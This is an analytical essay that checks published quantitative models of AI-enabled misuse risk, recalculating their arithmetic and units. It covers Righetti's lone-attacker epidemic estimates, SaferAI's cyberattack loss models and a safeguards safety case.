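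Righetti notes that this figure is biased downwards. A surgeon who has completed ten operations without a mistake is probably better than average, so the eleventh is more likely to go well than the average rate suggests. The table shows how much this can matter. In every row, an average of 3% of people would fail at any one step.

| How the 3% arises | Share who complete all 14 steps |
|---|---|
| Everyone has a 3% chance of failing each step | 65% |
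| Half have a 0.5% chance of failing each step, half 5.5% | 69% |
| One person in ten has a 30% chance of failing each step, the rest never fail | 90% |
| Three people in a hundred always fail, the rest never do | 97% |

Differences between people can only raise the result above 65%, up to a maximum of 97%. The result could fall below 65% if success at one step made failure at another more likely, for instance by using up money. In the worst case, a different 3% of people would fail at each of the 14 steps, and only 58% would finish.

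The 3% figure also has a unit problem. It comes from a study of 9,830 surgical operations, in which medical errors led to complications in about 2.7%. That is a rate per operation, and an operation has many steps. Righetti assumes that laboratory work is harder than surgery and so treats 65% as an upper bound. But a rate per operation gives little guidance on the chance of failing one step of a laboratory procedure, so the bound is weak.

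Righetti raised the success rate for the practical obstacles that follow the laboratory work for the same reason. The historical comparisons suggested a rate of about 20% for novices in general, but novices who had managed to make a virus would probably be unusually capable or persistent, and so more likely to overcome the remaining obstacles. Righetti adds that the adjustment should be small or zero if success in the laboratory is mostly luck. The text gives the adjusted rate as 50%, but the table of inputs to the model lists 26%. Using the higher figure would almost double the estimated number of science graduates who could carry out an attack.

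Hong and colleagues also allowed for this kind of link when they planned their trial. They assumed that 53%, 58.5% and 42% of people without AI would pass the three core tasks. If the tasks were independent, 13% would complete all three. Assuming a correlation of 0.40 between cell culture and virus production raised this figure to 18.8%. They assumed no link between cloning and the other two tasks, but in the trial, participants who produced the virus were much more likely than others to have completed cloning.

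Correlation causes another problem when AI changes who passes a stage. Suppose 1,000 people start a two-stage task. The 100 able ones have an 80% chance of passing each stage, and the other 900 have a 10% chance. AI then raises the less able people's chance of passing the first stage to 50% and changes nothing else.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Able people who pass the first stage | 80 | 80 |
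| Others who pass the first stage | 90 | 450 |
| People who pass both stages | 73 | 109 |
| Share of those reaching the second stage who pass it | 43% | 21% |

The 43% conditional rate is correct only for people who got through the first stage without AI. An analyst who applies it to the 530 people who got through with AI predicts 228 successes, more than twice the true 109. This makes the estimated uplift a factor of 3.1, when the actual factor is 1.5.

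Righetti's main AI scenario accounts for this by keeping the practical success rate at 26%, on the assumption that AI's help with practical obstacles roughly offsets the lower average ability of the people who now get that far. The two effects might not cancel exactly, but ignoring the drop in average ability would have been worse.

In Active Site's cloning task, more people reached the intermediate milestone with AI than without (22 vs. 18), but a smaller share of those who reached it completed the task (55% vs. 78%). AI may have helped weaker participants reach the milestone, or its advice may have been worse for the last part of the task. With so few people, chance could also explain the difference.

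### Two opposite fallacies

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a misuse of stage chains in which someone lists many stages, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a very small number. His main example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, based on six stages with a 50% chance at each. Trump had passed four of them when Yudkowsky wrote. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Success at the early stages was evidence that the later ones were easier than Silver had thought.

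Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes behind such estimates. People use unconditional probabilities, or adjust them too little when they imagine that the earlier stages succeeded. They forget alternative routes, so a stage looks necessary when an attacker could bypass it. And they avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Six stages at 50% each give an overall probability of 1.6%, and twelve give 0.02%.

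Splitting a stage into smaller ones should leave the final answer unchanged, because each smaller step is easier to pass. But it is hard to adjust the rates accordingly, as Righetti's comparisons for experts show. Besides the 14 steps with a 3% error rate each, Righetti considers 100 routine actions with a 2% error rate each, which gives an overall success rate of only 13%. If both describe the same procedure, a 2% error rate per action amounts to an error rate of about 13% per step, more than four times the 3% in the other calculation.

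The number of stages affects estimated uplift too. If AI raises the probability of success at every stage from 50% to 60%, the risk ratio is 1.7 with three stages, 3.0 with six and 8.9 with twelve. An analyst who adds stages to show that attacks are unlikely lowers the baseline but also raises the estimated risk ratio.

Yudkowsky's recommendation never to use this style of reasoning goes too far, as Kaufman (2016) argued in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Yudkowsky had singled out Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman answered that his probabilities were conditional and that there was only one likely route to success. He added that businesses routinely use the method to predict how many potential customers will buy, and that it does much better than guessing the final rate directly.

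Businesses, though, can count how many customers move from each step to the next. Nobody has such counts for people who have made a virus and are trying to release it, so an analyst has to imagine what those people would be like. Kaufman concedes that it is very hard to take in a series of surprising successes one has only imagined, and sees this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

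*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) makes the stronger claim that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers even when the probabilities are conditional. This can happen when the analyst's uncertainty about every stage depends on the same unknown. Suppose each of four stages has a conditional rate of either 10% or 50%, depending on whether novices can learn laboratory skills from text, and the analyst thinks the two cases equally likely. Using the average of 30% at each stage gives 0.8%. Calculating each case separately gives 0.01% and 6.25%, which average 3.1%, almost four times as much.

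The opposite mistake is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* explains that this is never possible. Yudkowsky also warned against the mistake in *Conjunction Fallacy*, citing a 1983 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In a misuse forecast, "a graduate with a grudge learns virology from a chatbot and starts an epidemic" may seem more likely than "a lone attacker starts an epidemic", because the details make a better story. But the first cannot be more likely, since every case of it is also a case of the second.

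The warning about conjunctions applies when someone judges a detailed scenario as a whole. A quick check is whether they rate the scenario as more probable than its least likely stage, with each stage's probability measured among everyone who starts the attack. Yudkowsky's warning applies when someone has multiplied many guessed rates and obtained a tiny number. The analyst should then ask how each rate would change if the earlier stages had succeeded, and whether the attack could succeed by another route.

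In Active Site's internet group, 6.6% completed all three tasks, which is between the estimates the two mistakes would give. Multiplying the task rates as if they were independent gives 1.2%, less than a fifth of the actual share. The lowest task rate was 11.8%, so at most 11.8% could have completed all three tasks, and the actual share was a little over half of that.

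## A published estimate of lone-attacker epidemics, checked line by line

Righetti's model, published by the research organisation GovAI, combines figures from trials, which measure one stage of an attack, and databases, which count one kind of event, to estimate the yearly risk from one narrow threat. In this threat, one person or a group of up to five makes and releases a virus without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. The release counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model leaves out states, larger groups and biological agents that do not spread between people, so Righetti suggests reading its results as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

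### Six factors and three populations

The model multiplies six factors for each of three populations: people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with science degrees, and everyone else. When a table cell shows two figures, the second is the value with AI.

| Factor | Unit | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | people who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
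| Laboratory success | share of people who could make a virus | 20%, 40% | 1%, 11% | 0.05%, 1% |
| Operational success | share of those who would overcome other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempt rate | attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Escalation | epidemics per release | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths | deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

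The units cancel correctly. The first three rows give a number of capable people, the attempt rate converts that to releases per year, and the last two rows give epidemics per year and then deaths per year.

The AI scenario assumes two future test results. In one, a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points. In the other, a panel gives attack plans written by graduates with AI a score of 7 out of 9, while teams with only the internet had scored 3.5. The second result doesn't change any number in the model because Righetti keeps operational success the same.

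| Result | Without AI | 90% range | With AI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 89,000 | 23,000–405,000 | 981,000 | 206,000–4.87 million |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 0.02%–1.40% | 1.05% | 0.15%–12.75% |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 | 146–35,000 | 14,000 | 1,200–305,000 |

A further scenario, in which AI also helps discover dangerous viruses, raises the yearly chance to 1.3% and deaths to 52,000. Deaths rise mainly because each epidemic kills more people. In the conclusion, Righetti calls this an "additional" increase of about 1 percentage point, but the 1.3% figure is about 1 point above the baseline and only 0.25 points above the first AI scenario.

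These results come from 100,000 simulated combinations of inputs. Multiplying the central inputs directly, which Righetti does not do, gives 0.16% without AI and 1.14% with it. These figures are close enough to the simulated results for checking the effect of each input, so the recalculated risks below all use this simpler method.

The population figures mostly hold up. For science graduates, Righetti multiplies 435,000 US degrees a year by 25 yearly cohorts, by the 60% who could afford an attempt, and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. This gives 23 million, close to the model's 20 million. The same steps give only about 87,000 biology PhDs, which Righetti raises to 150,000 after comparing the figure with private sources. With 87,000, the baseline risk would be 0.11%.

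The escalation factor is the product of three guesses, 40% × 50% × 80%, which is 16%, not the 20% used in the model. The 40% is the chance that at least one known strain could start an epidemic, so it is shared by all attackers, while the other two guesses apply to each release. If such a strain exists, 40% of releases (50% × 80%) would start an epidemic, twice the model's figure, and if none exists, no release of a known strain would. The average of these two cases is the right input for expected deaths, but it is not the success rate in either case.

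### What the reviewers estimated

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, reviewed the model in the spring of 2025. They gave their own range for each factor and then an overall judgement, which could differ from the model's result.

| Result | Righetti | All reviewers | Experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance without AI | 0.15% | 0.1% (0.01%–1%) | 0.2% (0.01%–1%) |
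| Yearly chance with AI | 1.05% | 0.6% (0.1%–3.3%) | 0.6% (0.08%–4.3%) |
| Deaths per year without AI | 2,000 | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 5,000 (58–237,000) |
| Deaths per year with AI | 14,000 | 8,000 (550–250,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

The reviewers' agreement is weaker support than it looks, because they had read a draft containing Righetti's own estimates. Some individual ranges did not overlap. Righetti accepts that the design gave reviewers more information but also anchored them.

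*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* provides a more independent comparison, because its respondents had not seen the model. Righetti reads their answers as a rise from 0.3% to about 2% a year, also roughly sevenfold. But the survey covered all human-caused epidemics, including laboratory accidents, and its answers on laboratory skill helped set one of the model's inputs.

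In the experts' column, the yearly chance of an epidemic triples with AI but deaths rise by only 40%, although the scenario does not assume that AI makes epidemics milder. Each figure is a separate median across six experts, and the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on another. The column therefore does not describe any one expert's view, and dividing one row by another does not give a meaningful number.

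### Eleven times the capable people, seven times the risk

With AI, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold. The breakdown by population shows why.

| Population | Capable people without AI | With AI | Releases per 1,000 years without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 20,000 | 40,000 | 6.0 | 12.1 |
| Science graduates | 52,000 | 572,000 | 1.6 | 34.3 |
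| Everyone else | 26,000 | 520,000 | 0.3 | 10.4 |
| Total | 98,000 | 1.13 million | 7.9 | 56.8 |

Without AI, biology PhDs are a fifth of the capable people but account for about three-quarters of the releases, because in the model they attempt an attack ten times as often as science graduates and 30 times as often as everyone else. AI only doubles the number of capable PhDs, and almost all the newly capable people come from the other two groups, which rarely attempt attacks.

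The gap would be even wider if Righetti had not also doubled the attempt rate of those two populations, because the risk would then rise by a factor of 4.4. One reviewer declined to raise the attempt rate because doing so seemed "too speculative". The two changes strongly reinforce each other in Righetti's simulations. Raising science graduates' laboratory success to 10% leaves the median below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising their attempt rate to one per million leaves it below 33,000, but doing both takes it above 100,000.

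Righetti explains why laboratory success rises for PhDs and science graduates, but not why it rises twentyfold, from 0.05% to 1%, for everyone else. That group accounts for 18% of the risk with AI. The summary tables round the 0.05% up to 0.1%, which makes the rise look tenfold.

Splitting people by training greatly affects the result. Treating all 220 million people as a single population, with average success and attempt rates, would give a yearly chance of 0.02% without AI and 0.54% with it, an apparent 23-fold increase. The baseline would be too low because the most capable people also try most often, which averaging hides. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* similarly sets a separate success rate for each type of attacker at each stage.

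### Attempts per year against the record

Multiplying each population by its attempt rate gives the model's expected number of serious attempts per year, a figure Righetti never states. An attempt here means at least a month of sustained effort.

| Population | Attempts per year | Attempts in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.045 | 1.4 |
| Science graduates | 0.6 | 18 |
| Everyone else | 2.0 | 60 |
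| Total | 2.6 | 79 |

The third row may be too low. The model's range for everyone else's attempt rate is 0.003 to 0.3 per million, the same as for science graduates. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is 0.03, not the stated 0.01. The attack probability that Righetti lists for that population also fits 0.03 better. At that rate, the total would be 6.6 attempts a year.

Righetti does not run a backcast, which would apply the model to past years and compare the result with what happened. A backcast of epidemics would be of little use, because 30 years without an epidemic are likely whether the annual probability is 0.15% or 1.05%. Righetti cites a similar warning from JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, about backcasting rare events.

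Attempts are a better test because the model predicts many more of them. It predicts 79 attempts in 30 years, but there are only 13 recorded cases of people pursuing a biological agent other than a toxin, and few of those people wanted an epidemic. The populations were smaller in the 1990s, so adjusting for this would bring the prediction somewhat below 79, but the gap would still be large.

Righetti argues that recorded cases are an undercount because some plots never become public, and the model's assumptions about persistence support this. The model assumes that only 32% of people who put in a month continue for three months, which would leave 25 longer efforts out of the 79. Someone who reads papers and buys equipment for six weeks and then loses interest may leave no trace. If only the longer efforts reach a database, the model's figure is about twice the 13 recorded cases. The gap is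 larger for people with degrees. The model implies six longer efforts by graduates, while Rose Hadshar, who built a database of cases for the project, found about two graduates who might have switched to epidemic agents.

The record is least informative about biology PhDs, who account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk. The model predicts only one or two attempts by them in 30 years, so finding none or one would be compatible with a rate several times higher or lower. The 60 attempts it predicts by everyone else are the hardest to reconcile with the record, but they contribute only 3% of the baseline risk.

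The appendix's conclusion of one attempt per billion person-years would give about seven attempts in 30 years across all three populations, which would fit the record without any undercounting. Righetti says this rate means one attempt per 25 years among 20 million graduates, but the correct figure is one per 50 years. In the main model, these graduates make one attempt every 20 months.

### A three-month gain for people who quit sooner

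The largest change in the AI scenario is the rise in science graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11%. Righetti gets the 11% by adding the trial's 10 percentage points to the model's 1%, but the 10 points would apply to participants who work for three months, whereas the 1% is an average over everyone who works for at least a month.

The 1% can be rebuilt from the model's persistence rates and the survey's median answers.

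| How long people continue | Share of those who start | Chance of success | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 68% | about 0% | 0% |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28% |
| A year or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56% |
| All | 100% | | 0.97% |

If AI adds 10 percentage points for everyone who lasts at least three months and nothing for those who stop earlier, the average success rate rises to about 4.2%, not 11%. The mismatch is easy to miss because the expected success rate after three months without AI, 0.8%, is close to the 1% average.

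Appendix 3.1, which defines the trial, does not adjust for persistence. It describes 100 science graduates with three months, $100,000 to spend, access to an equipped laboratory and payment for success. Most such people would stay in the trial. In Active Site's eight-week trial, only about one participant in six left early or missed too many sessions. In the model, by contrast, two in three lone attackers stop within three months.

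The correct average could be higher than 4.2%. Good advice might let some people finish in two months or keep others from giving up, and those who work for a year might gain more than the 10 points measured after three months. But if people who stop early gain nothing, the rest would have to gain 31 points on average to justify the model's 11%. Righetti notes elsewhere that AI would need to help people who stop after three to six months, because few continue for longer, but the scenario's arithmetic does not account for this.

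### A success rate labelled as a failure rate

The model's summary tables describe operational success as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the main text uses the same figures as the share who succeed. The main text is right, because 33,000 PhDs with the necessary laboratory skill become 22,000 capable attackers, a success rate of about 67%. The tables' wording would also mean that PhDs are more likely to fail than novices, whereas Righetti argues that PhDs have better cover stories.

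A reader who took the label literally would use 33% for PhDs and 74% for the other two populations. Checking only the baseline would not reveal the mistake, because the lower figure for PhDs and the higher one for novices happen to offset each other, leaving the baseline almost unchanged at 0.16%. With AI, most of the risk comes from novices, so the yearly chance would be 2.7%, more than double the correct product.

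The report gives three values for novices: 50% in the text, 26% in the detailed tables, and 33% in the summary at the front. The 26% and 33% may be the median and mean of the same distribution. If the range of 10% to 70% is lognormal (the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve), its median is 26% and its mean is 32%. That would not explain the 50%, which may be left over from an earlier draft.

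### Medians reported as expected deaths

Righetti calls the figures of 2,000 and 14,000 "expected deaths", but they are medians. A caption and a passage on the simulations confirm this. So does the arithmetic, since a 0.15% annual chance of 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, not 2,000.

Each simulated run draws one value for every input and multiplies them to get the expected deaths if those values were right. The median across runs was about 2,000 deaths. Expected deaths, given uncertainty about the inputs, is the average over all runs, and a small share of runs with very high death counts raises that average far above the median.

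The published range is enough for a rough correction. If the baseline is lognormal, with 5% of runs below 146 and 5% above 35,000, its median is the square root of 146 × 35,000, about 2,260. Its spread is

σ = ln(35,000 / 146) / 3.29 = 1.67

and its mean is

2,260 × e^(σ²/2) = 2,260 × 4.0 ≈ 9,000

Fitting lognormal distributions to the inputs' published ranges and multiplying their means gives a higher baseline, about 14,000. Either way, the baseline is at least four times the published 2,000.

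The results with AI fit a lognormal distribution less well, because their range implies a median of 19,000 rather than 14,000. The mean is about 58,000 with the lower median and 79,000 with the higher one, so the expected increase due to AI would be 50,000 to 70,000 deaths a year. The published figure of 12,000 is the difference between two medians. Replacing it with the expected increase would proportionally raise the $100 billion a year that Righetti derives from it.

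The reviewers' median baseline is also 2,000 deaths, but their wider range implies a mean of at least 14,000, so by the mean they were more worried than Righetti.

The count of capable people also mixes medians and means. One table lists 22,000 PhDs, 100,000 science graduates and 49,000 others, which add up to 171,000, but it gives the total as 89,000. The figures for the separate populations are probably closer to means, while the total is a median.

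In the instructions to reviewers, Righetti warned that most of the expected damage might come from extreme outcomes. The example was a 50% chance of 10,000 deaths, a 40% chance of 100,000 and a 10% chance of 10 million. The expected total was given as 1.4 million deaths, with two-thirds from the worst case. The correct total is about 1.05 million, with 96% from the worst case, which strengthens the warning.

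### Which corrections matter

The check is possible only because Righetti published every input with its range, explained most of the adjustments, and put a working version of the model online. The table shows how each change, made on its own, affects the published figures of 0.15% and 1.05%.

| Change to the inputs | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 1.1% | 7.2 |
| Escalation of 16% instead of 20% | 0.13% | 0.9% | 7.2 |
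| Novices' operational success of 33% instead of 26% | 0.17% | 1.4% | 8.3 |
| Novices' operational success of 50% instead of 26% | 0.19% | 2.0% | 10 |
| No rise in novices' attempt rate | 0.16% | 0.7% | 4.4 |
| Novices' laboratory gain only for those who last three months | 0.16% | 0.6% | 3.7 |
| All attempt rates 30 times lower | 0.005% | 0.04% | 7.2 |

These changes cannot reverse the finding that AI raises the risk, because the scenario assumes that AI makes more people capable. The model adds only an estimate of the size of that increase. Rounding the escalation factor and mislabelling operational success have little effect on the estimate, provided readers use the figures as success rates. Correcting the persistence mismatch roughly halves the risk with AI, to 0.6%, which is still well inside the published range.

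Only the lower attempt rate takes both results below their published ranges. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a 2025 survey that also covers Righetti's model, makes the general point that confidence in a product of factors requires very high confidence in each factor.

The first main correction, using means, raises estimated deaths with AI from 14,000 to between 58,000 and 79,000 a year. The second, allowing for persistence, then lowers them to roughly 30,000 to 40,000. Subtracting the corrected baseline of 9,000 leaves 20,000 to 30,000 extra deaths a year, about twice the published 12,000. Using the appendix's attempt rate instead of the model's gives 700 to 1,000 extra deaths. Righetti expects further research to reduce uncertainty about the attempt rate less than about the other factors, though government agencies with access to information on unpublished plots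 may be able to do more.

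## Estimates of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cybercrime is common enough to produce records of victims, ransoms and convictions, so estimating AI-assisted cybercrime takes less guesswork about attempts than estimating epidemic terrorism. But victims, ransoms and convictions are different units, and analysts can easily mix them up.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 paper from a team led by the research organisation SaferAI, presents the most detailed public estimates in the form of nine risk models. The attacks modelled range from an amateur diverting invoice payments to a state agency stealing weapons designs. Each model uses the four-factor product of Murray and colleagues.

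### A ransomware baseline

The team published one baseline in full, which covers groups of about ten criminals who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, copy their data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom.

| Factor | Unit | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts | attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Success | successes per attempt | | 6.4% | |
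| Recovery cost | dollars per success | $0.3 million | $0.65 million | $1.5 million |
| Ransom | average dollars per success | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |

Multiplying the most likely values gives about $102 million a year.

The team calculated the attack's success rate by multiplying the success rates of its steps. They drew the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 kinds, such as gaining access to a network. They kept only the actions whose failure would end the attack, and estimated each one's success rate given success at the previous step. In this model, nine steps have rates between 50% and 90%, which multiply to 6.4%. The team left out hiding from security software because the other rates already included its effect.

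Only about 30% of victims pay the ransom. The model accounts for this in the harm factor, where an average payment of $550,000 becomes $165,000 per successful attack. Adding payment as a tenth step would apply the 30% to ransoms twice and wrongly reduce recovery costs, which victims bear whether or not they pay.

In this model, an attempt begins when a group tries to break into a chosen company. Other definitions give very different numbers. The team consulted one source that reported 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022, or about 160,000 for each of the roughly 3,000 people the team assumes carry out such attacks. That total probably includes every phishing email or automated scan. Multiplying it by the 6.4% success rate would give more than 31 million successful attacks. In another of the nine models, an attempt begins only when someone clicks on a phishing email, whereas in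 the earlier phishing example every email was an attempt.

### Groups, people and attacks

The figure of 200 attempts per group is a compromise between three calculations: 150 based on working time, 400 based on the number of successes a group might need to stay motivated, and 350 based on historical cases. The historical calculation mixes groups with individual people.

Three of the estimate's four sources give about three to six successes a year per affiliate, meaning a person or group that carries out attacks with ransomware from a supplier. The fourth, based on two criminal convictions, gives four to six per person. The team treated all four sources as evidence for three or four successes per person, divided by a success rate of about 10% to get 35 attempts, and multiplied by ten members to get 350 attempts per group. If each affiliate in the first three sources were a group of ten, the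 answer would be about 35 attempts per group.

But most affiliates are smaller than that. The team assumes 700 affiliates with about 3,000 members, or just over four each. At that size, three to six successes per affiliate would be about 7 to 14 for a group of ten. The final figure of 200 attempts implies 13 successes, near the top of that range, while 350 attempts would imply 22.

The estimate of ten groups also has a unit problem. The team started with 200 ten-person groups and assumed that 40% attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the remaining groups get in through software flaws. These percentages come mainly from data on attacks and victims, not on groups. If every group varies its methods, all 200 make such attacks, but each makes only about nine a year. The total is close to 2,000 attempts either way, so the baseline barely changes.

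Uplift in this model can include existing criminals changing targets. If AI leads a group to switch from attacking large companies to attacking small ones, the number of actors in the model rises without any new criminals, a possibility the team's experts discussed. Adding up the increases across several models could count the group's arrival in one model and miss its departure from another.

The team also checked the baseline against ransom payments. If all 3,000 people earned as much as those in the model, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million that the cryptocurrency analysis company Chainalysis reported for 2024. The comparison supports the overall scale but not the individual factors, because twice as many attempts at half the success rate would give the same total.

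### From test scores to simulated losses

To estimate what AI adds, the team linked the factors to two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench contains exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Experts imagined that attackers had an AI model able to solve a particular task and all easier ones. For each factor, they then gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

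Nine security experts made the estimates for the ransomware model, in two rounds with a discussion between them. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert made 50 sets of estimates. For the other eight models, the team simulated the experts by having the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

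A simulation combines the estimates by repeatedly picking one expert at random, drawing a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplying the values. The results form a distribution. Taking all the values in each run from one expert preserves the effect of someone who is pessimistic about every factor. The distribution describes uncertainty about average annual harm, so its 95th percentile is not the loss to expect in one year out of 20.

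A benchmark score counts solved tasks, but the experts' estimates depend on the hardest task an AI system can solve, so the team converted one into the other with a rough method. The best system it found had solved five BountyBench tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those and three harder ones. The system also had up to three tries at each task, whereas the risk model assumes one.

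### What the models estimate

For the ransomware model, the simulated experts' estimates gave these annual losses:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best as of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Able to solve all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The most likely loss with October 2025 AI, $103 million, is not comparable with the $102 million baseline, because it is the peak of a skewed distribution and the baseline is a product of most likely values. Multiplying the most likely values with AI gives about $260 million, 2.5 times the baseline. More than half of that increase, on a multiplicative scale, comes from the success rate, which rises from 6.4% to about 11%.

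AI as of October 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine models and lowered it in two, the models of state espionage and of ransomware attacks on large companies. For those two, the simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The team also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same, so part of the apparent fall in risk may come from how the experts expressed uncertainty.

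The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs, although neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The simulated experts' estimates were based on the general judgement that AI helps write personalised emails.

The human experts expected much larger increases for the ransomware model than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups mostly agreed on success rates, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors, were up to 70% lower. If the human experts are closer to the truth, the other eight models probably underestimate uplift. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. AI has since advanced well beyond the October 2025 systems, so the estimates for solved benchmarks may now be more relevant.

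### More attacks, better attacks and larger targets

The paper distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Volume uplift is the total number of attempts with AI divided by the total without it, so it reflects both more attackers and more attempts per attacker. Efficacy uplift is the probability that an attempt succeeds with AI divided by the probability without it. Target uplift is attackers' increased ability to attack larger, richer or better-defended victims.

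With October 2025 AI, volume rose most for amateur phishing and for data theft with purchased passwords. Efficacy rose in seven of the nine models. Attempts per actor were never the largest source of change, partly because the simulated experts predicted that more attacks would attract more police attention.

Target uplift has no formula, so the team compared models of similar attacks on small and large targets. In the ransomware models, more groups attacked small companies, but the number attacking large ones barely changed. In the infrastructure models, the number of actors attacking large facilities grew faster than the number attacking small ones, but the number of successful attacks on large facilities grew more slowly.

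Suppose a group causes $10 million of harm a year by attacking small companies. AI lets it switch to large ones, where it succeeds less often but causes $25 million of harm a year. The uplift is $15 million a year. An analyst who adds the group to the large-company model without removing it from the small-company model would estimate the uplift at $25 million. A measure of efficacy across all the group's attempts would show a decline, even though AI has made the group more harmful.

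Estimates of volume and efficacy can also both include the same benefit. Suppose a group has 1,000 working days a year and spends five on each attempt, so it makes 200 attempts, of which 5% succeed. AI then halves the time each task takes. The group can make twice as many attempts, put twice as much work into each, or divide the saved time between the two. Suppose also that doubling the work on each attempt raises the success rate to 8%.

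| Use of the saved time | Attempts | Success rate | Successes | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 200 | 5% | 10 | 1,000 |
| All on more attempts | 400 | 5% | 20 | 1,000 |
| All on more work per attempt | 200 | 8% | 16 | 1,000 |
| Half the days on each | 300 | 6% | 18 | 1,000 |
| Both gains entered in full | 400 | 8% | 32 | 2,000 |

Adding up the working days shows that the last row requires twice as many as the group has. The row gives a 3.2-fold increase in successes, but the group can at most double them. This error can occur when experts estimate the number of attempts and the chance of success separately, and assume each time that all the saved hours go to the factor they are estimating.

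The number of attempts and the chance of success can both legitimately rise if AI has separate effects, for instance if it saves time and also gives better advice. Speed alone can raise both, because a faster intruder has time for more attempts and is harder to catch. In the ransomware discussions, experts cited faster technical work as a reason for more attempts, and speed and the automation of hours of work as reasons for higher success at some steps. The lower risk of detection is a separate benefit, but a group cannot use the same saved hours both to make more attempts and to improve its chance of success in each one.

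### A model with a fixed number of attempts

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, avoid this form of double-counting by fixing the number of attempts per year. Their uplift model covers novices, and an attempt means more than two weeks of effort by one person to cause large-scale harm. The calculation is

harm per year = attempts per year × average chance of success × harm per success

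The average chance of success is ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, where f(t) describes how long people work on their attempts and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The model assumes that AI affects risk only by changing how long success takes, so AI changes p(t) but not f(t).

Suppose there are ten attempted cyberattacks a year and AI lets people work twice as fast, so they can do a year's work in six months.

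| Time spent | Share of attempts | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 6 months | 30% | 2% | 5% |
| 12 months | 20% | 5% | 8% |
| Average | | 1.6% | 3.35% |

Successes rise from 0.16 to 0.335 a year, an uplift of 0.175. All the saved time is spent raising the chance of success, so it cannot also be counted as time for extra attempts.

A fixed number of attempts leaves out people who try only because AI makes success look possible, and people who fail sooner and start again. If AI raised the number of attempts from 10 to 15, the uplift would be about 0.34 if the newcomers worked as long as everyone else, almost twice as high as with 10 attempts, but only 0.2 if they all stopped after a month. The model also rules out success in less than two weeks, which would be wrong if AI made the work fast enough.

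Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false but argue that developers can make all of them conservative. Even a high fixed number of attempts may not be conservative. With 15 attempts both with and without AI, the uplift in the example is 0.26, still below 0.34, because the calculation also adds the five extra attempts to the world without AI. In cybercrime, where a group can start another attempt within days, a fixed number would leave out one of the most direct effects of faster work.

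### Counts of software flaws

Public discussion of AI and hacking often uses another unit, the software flaw. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), from the security firm VulnCheck, counts 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. That is 1.4% of the flaws published in the same period, which implies a total of about 35,000. Cisco Talos' *Patch, Track, Repeat* gives 48,196 published flaws for all of 2025, so the rate of publication rose by almost half.

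If the total number of flaws doubled and the percentage exploited stayed at 1.4%, twice as many flaws would be exploited. The number can rise even when the percentage falls. VulnCheck's figure for the first half of 2025 was 1.9%. If half of that year's flaws appeared by the end of June, about 460 would have been exploited, fewer than the 495 a year later.

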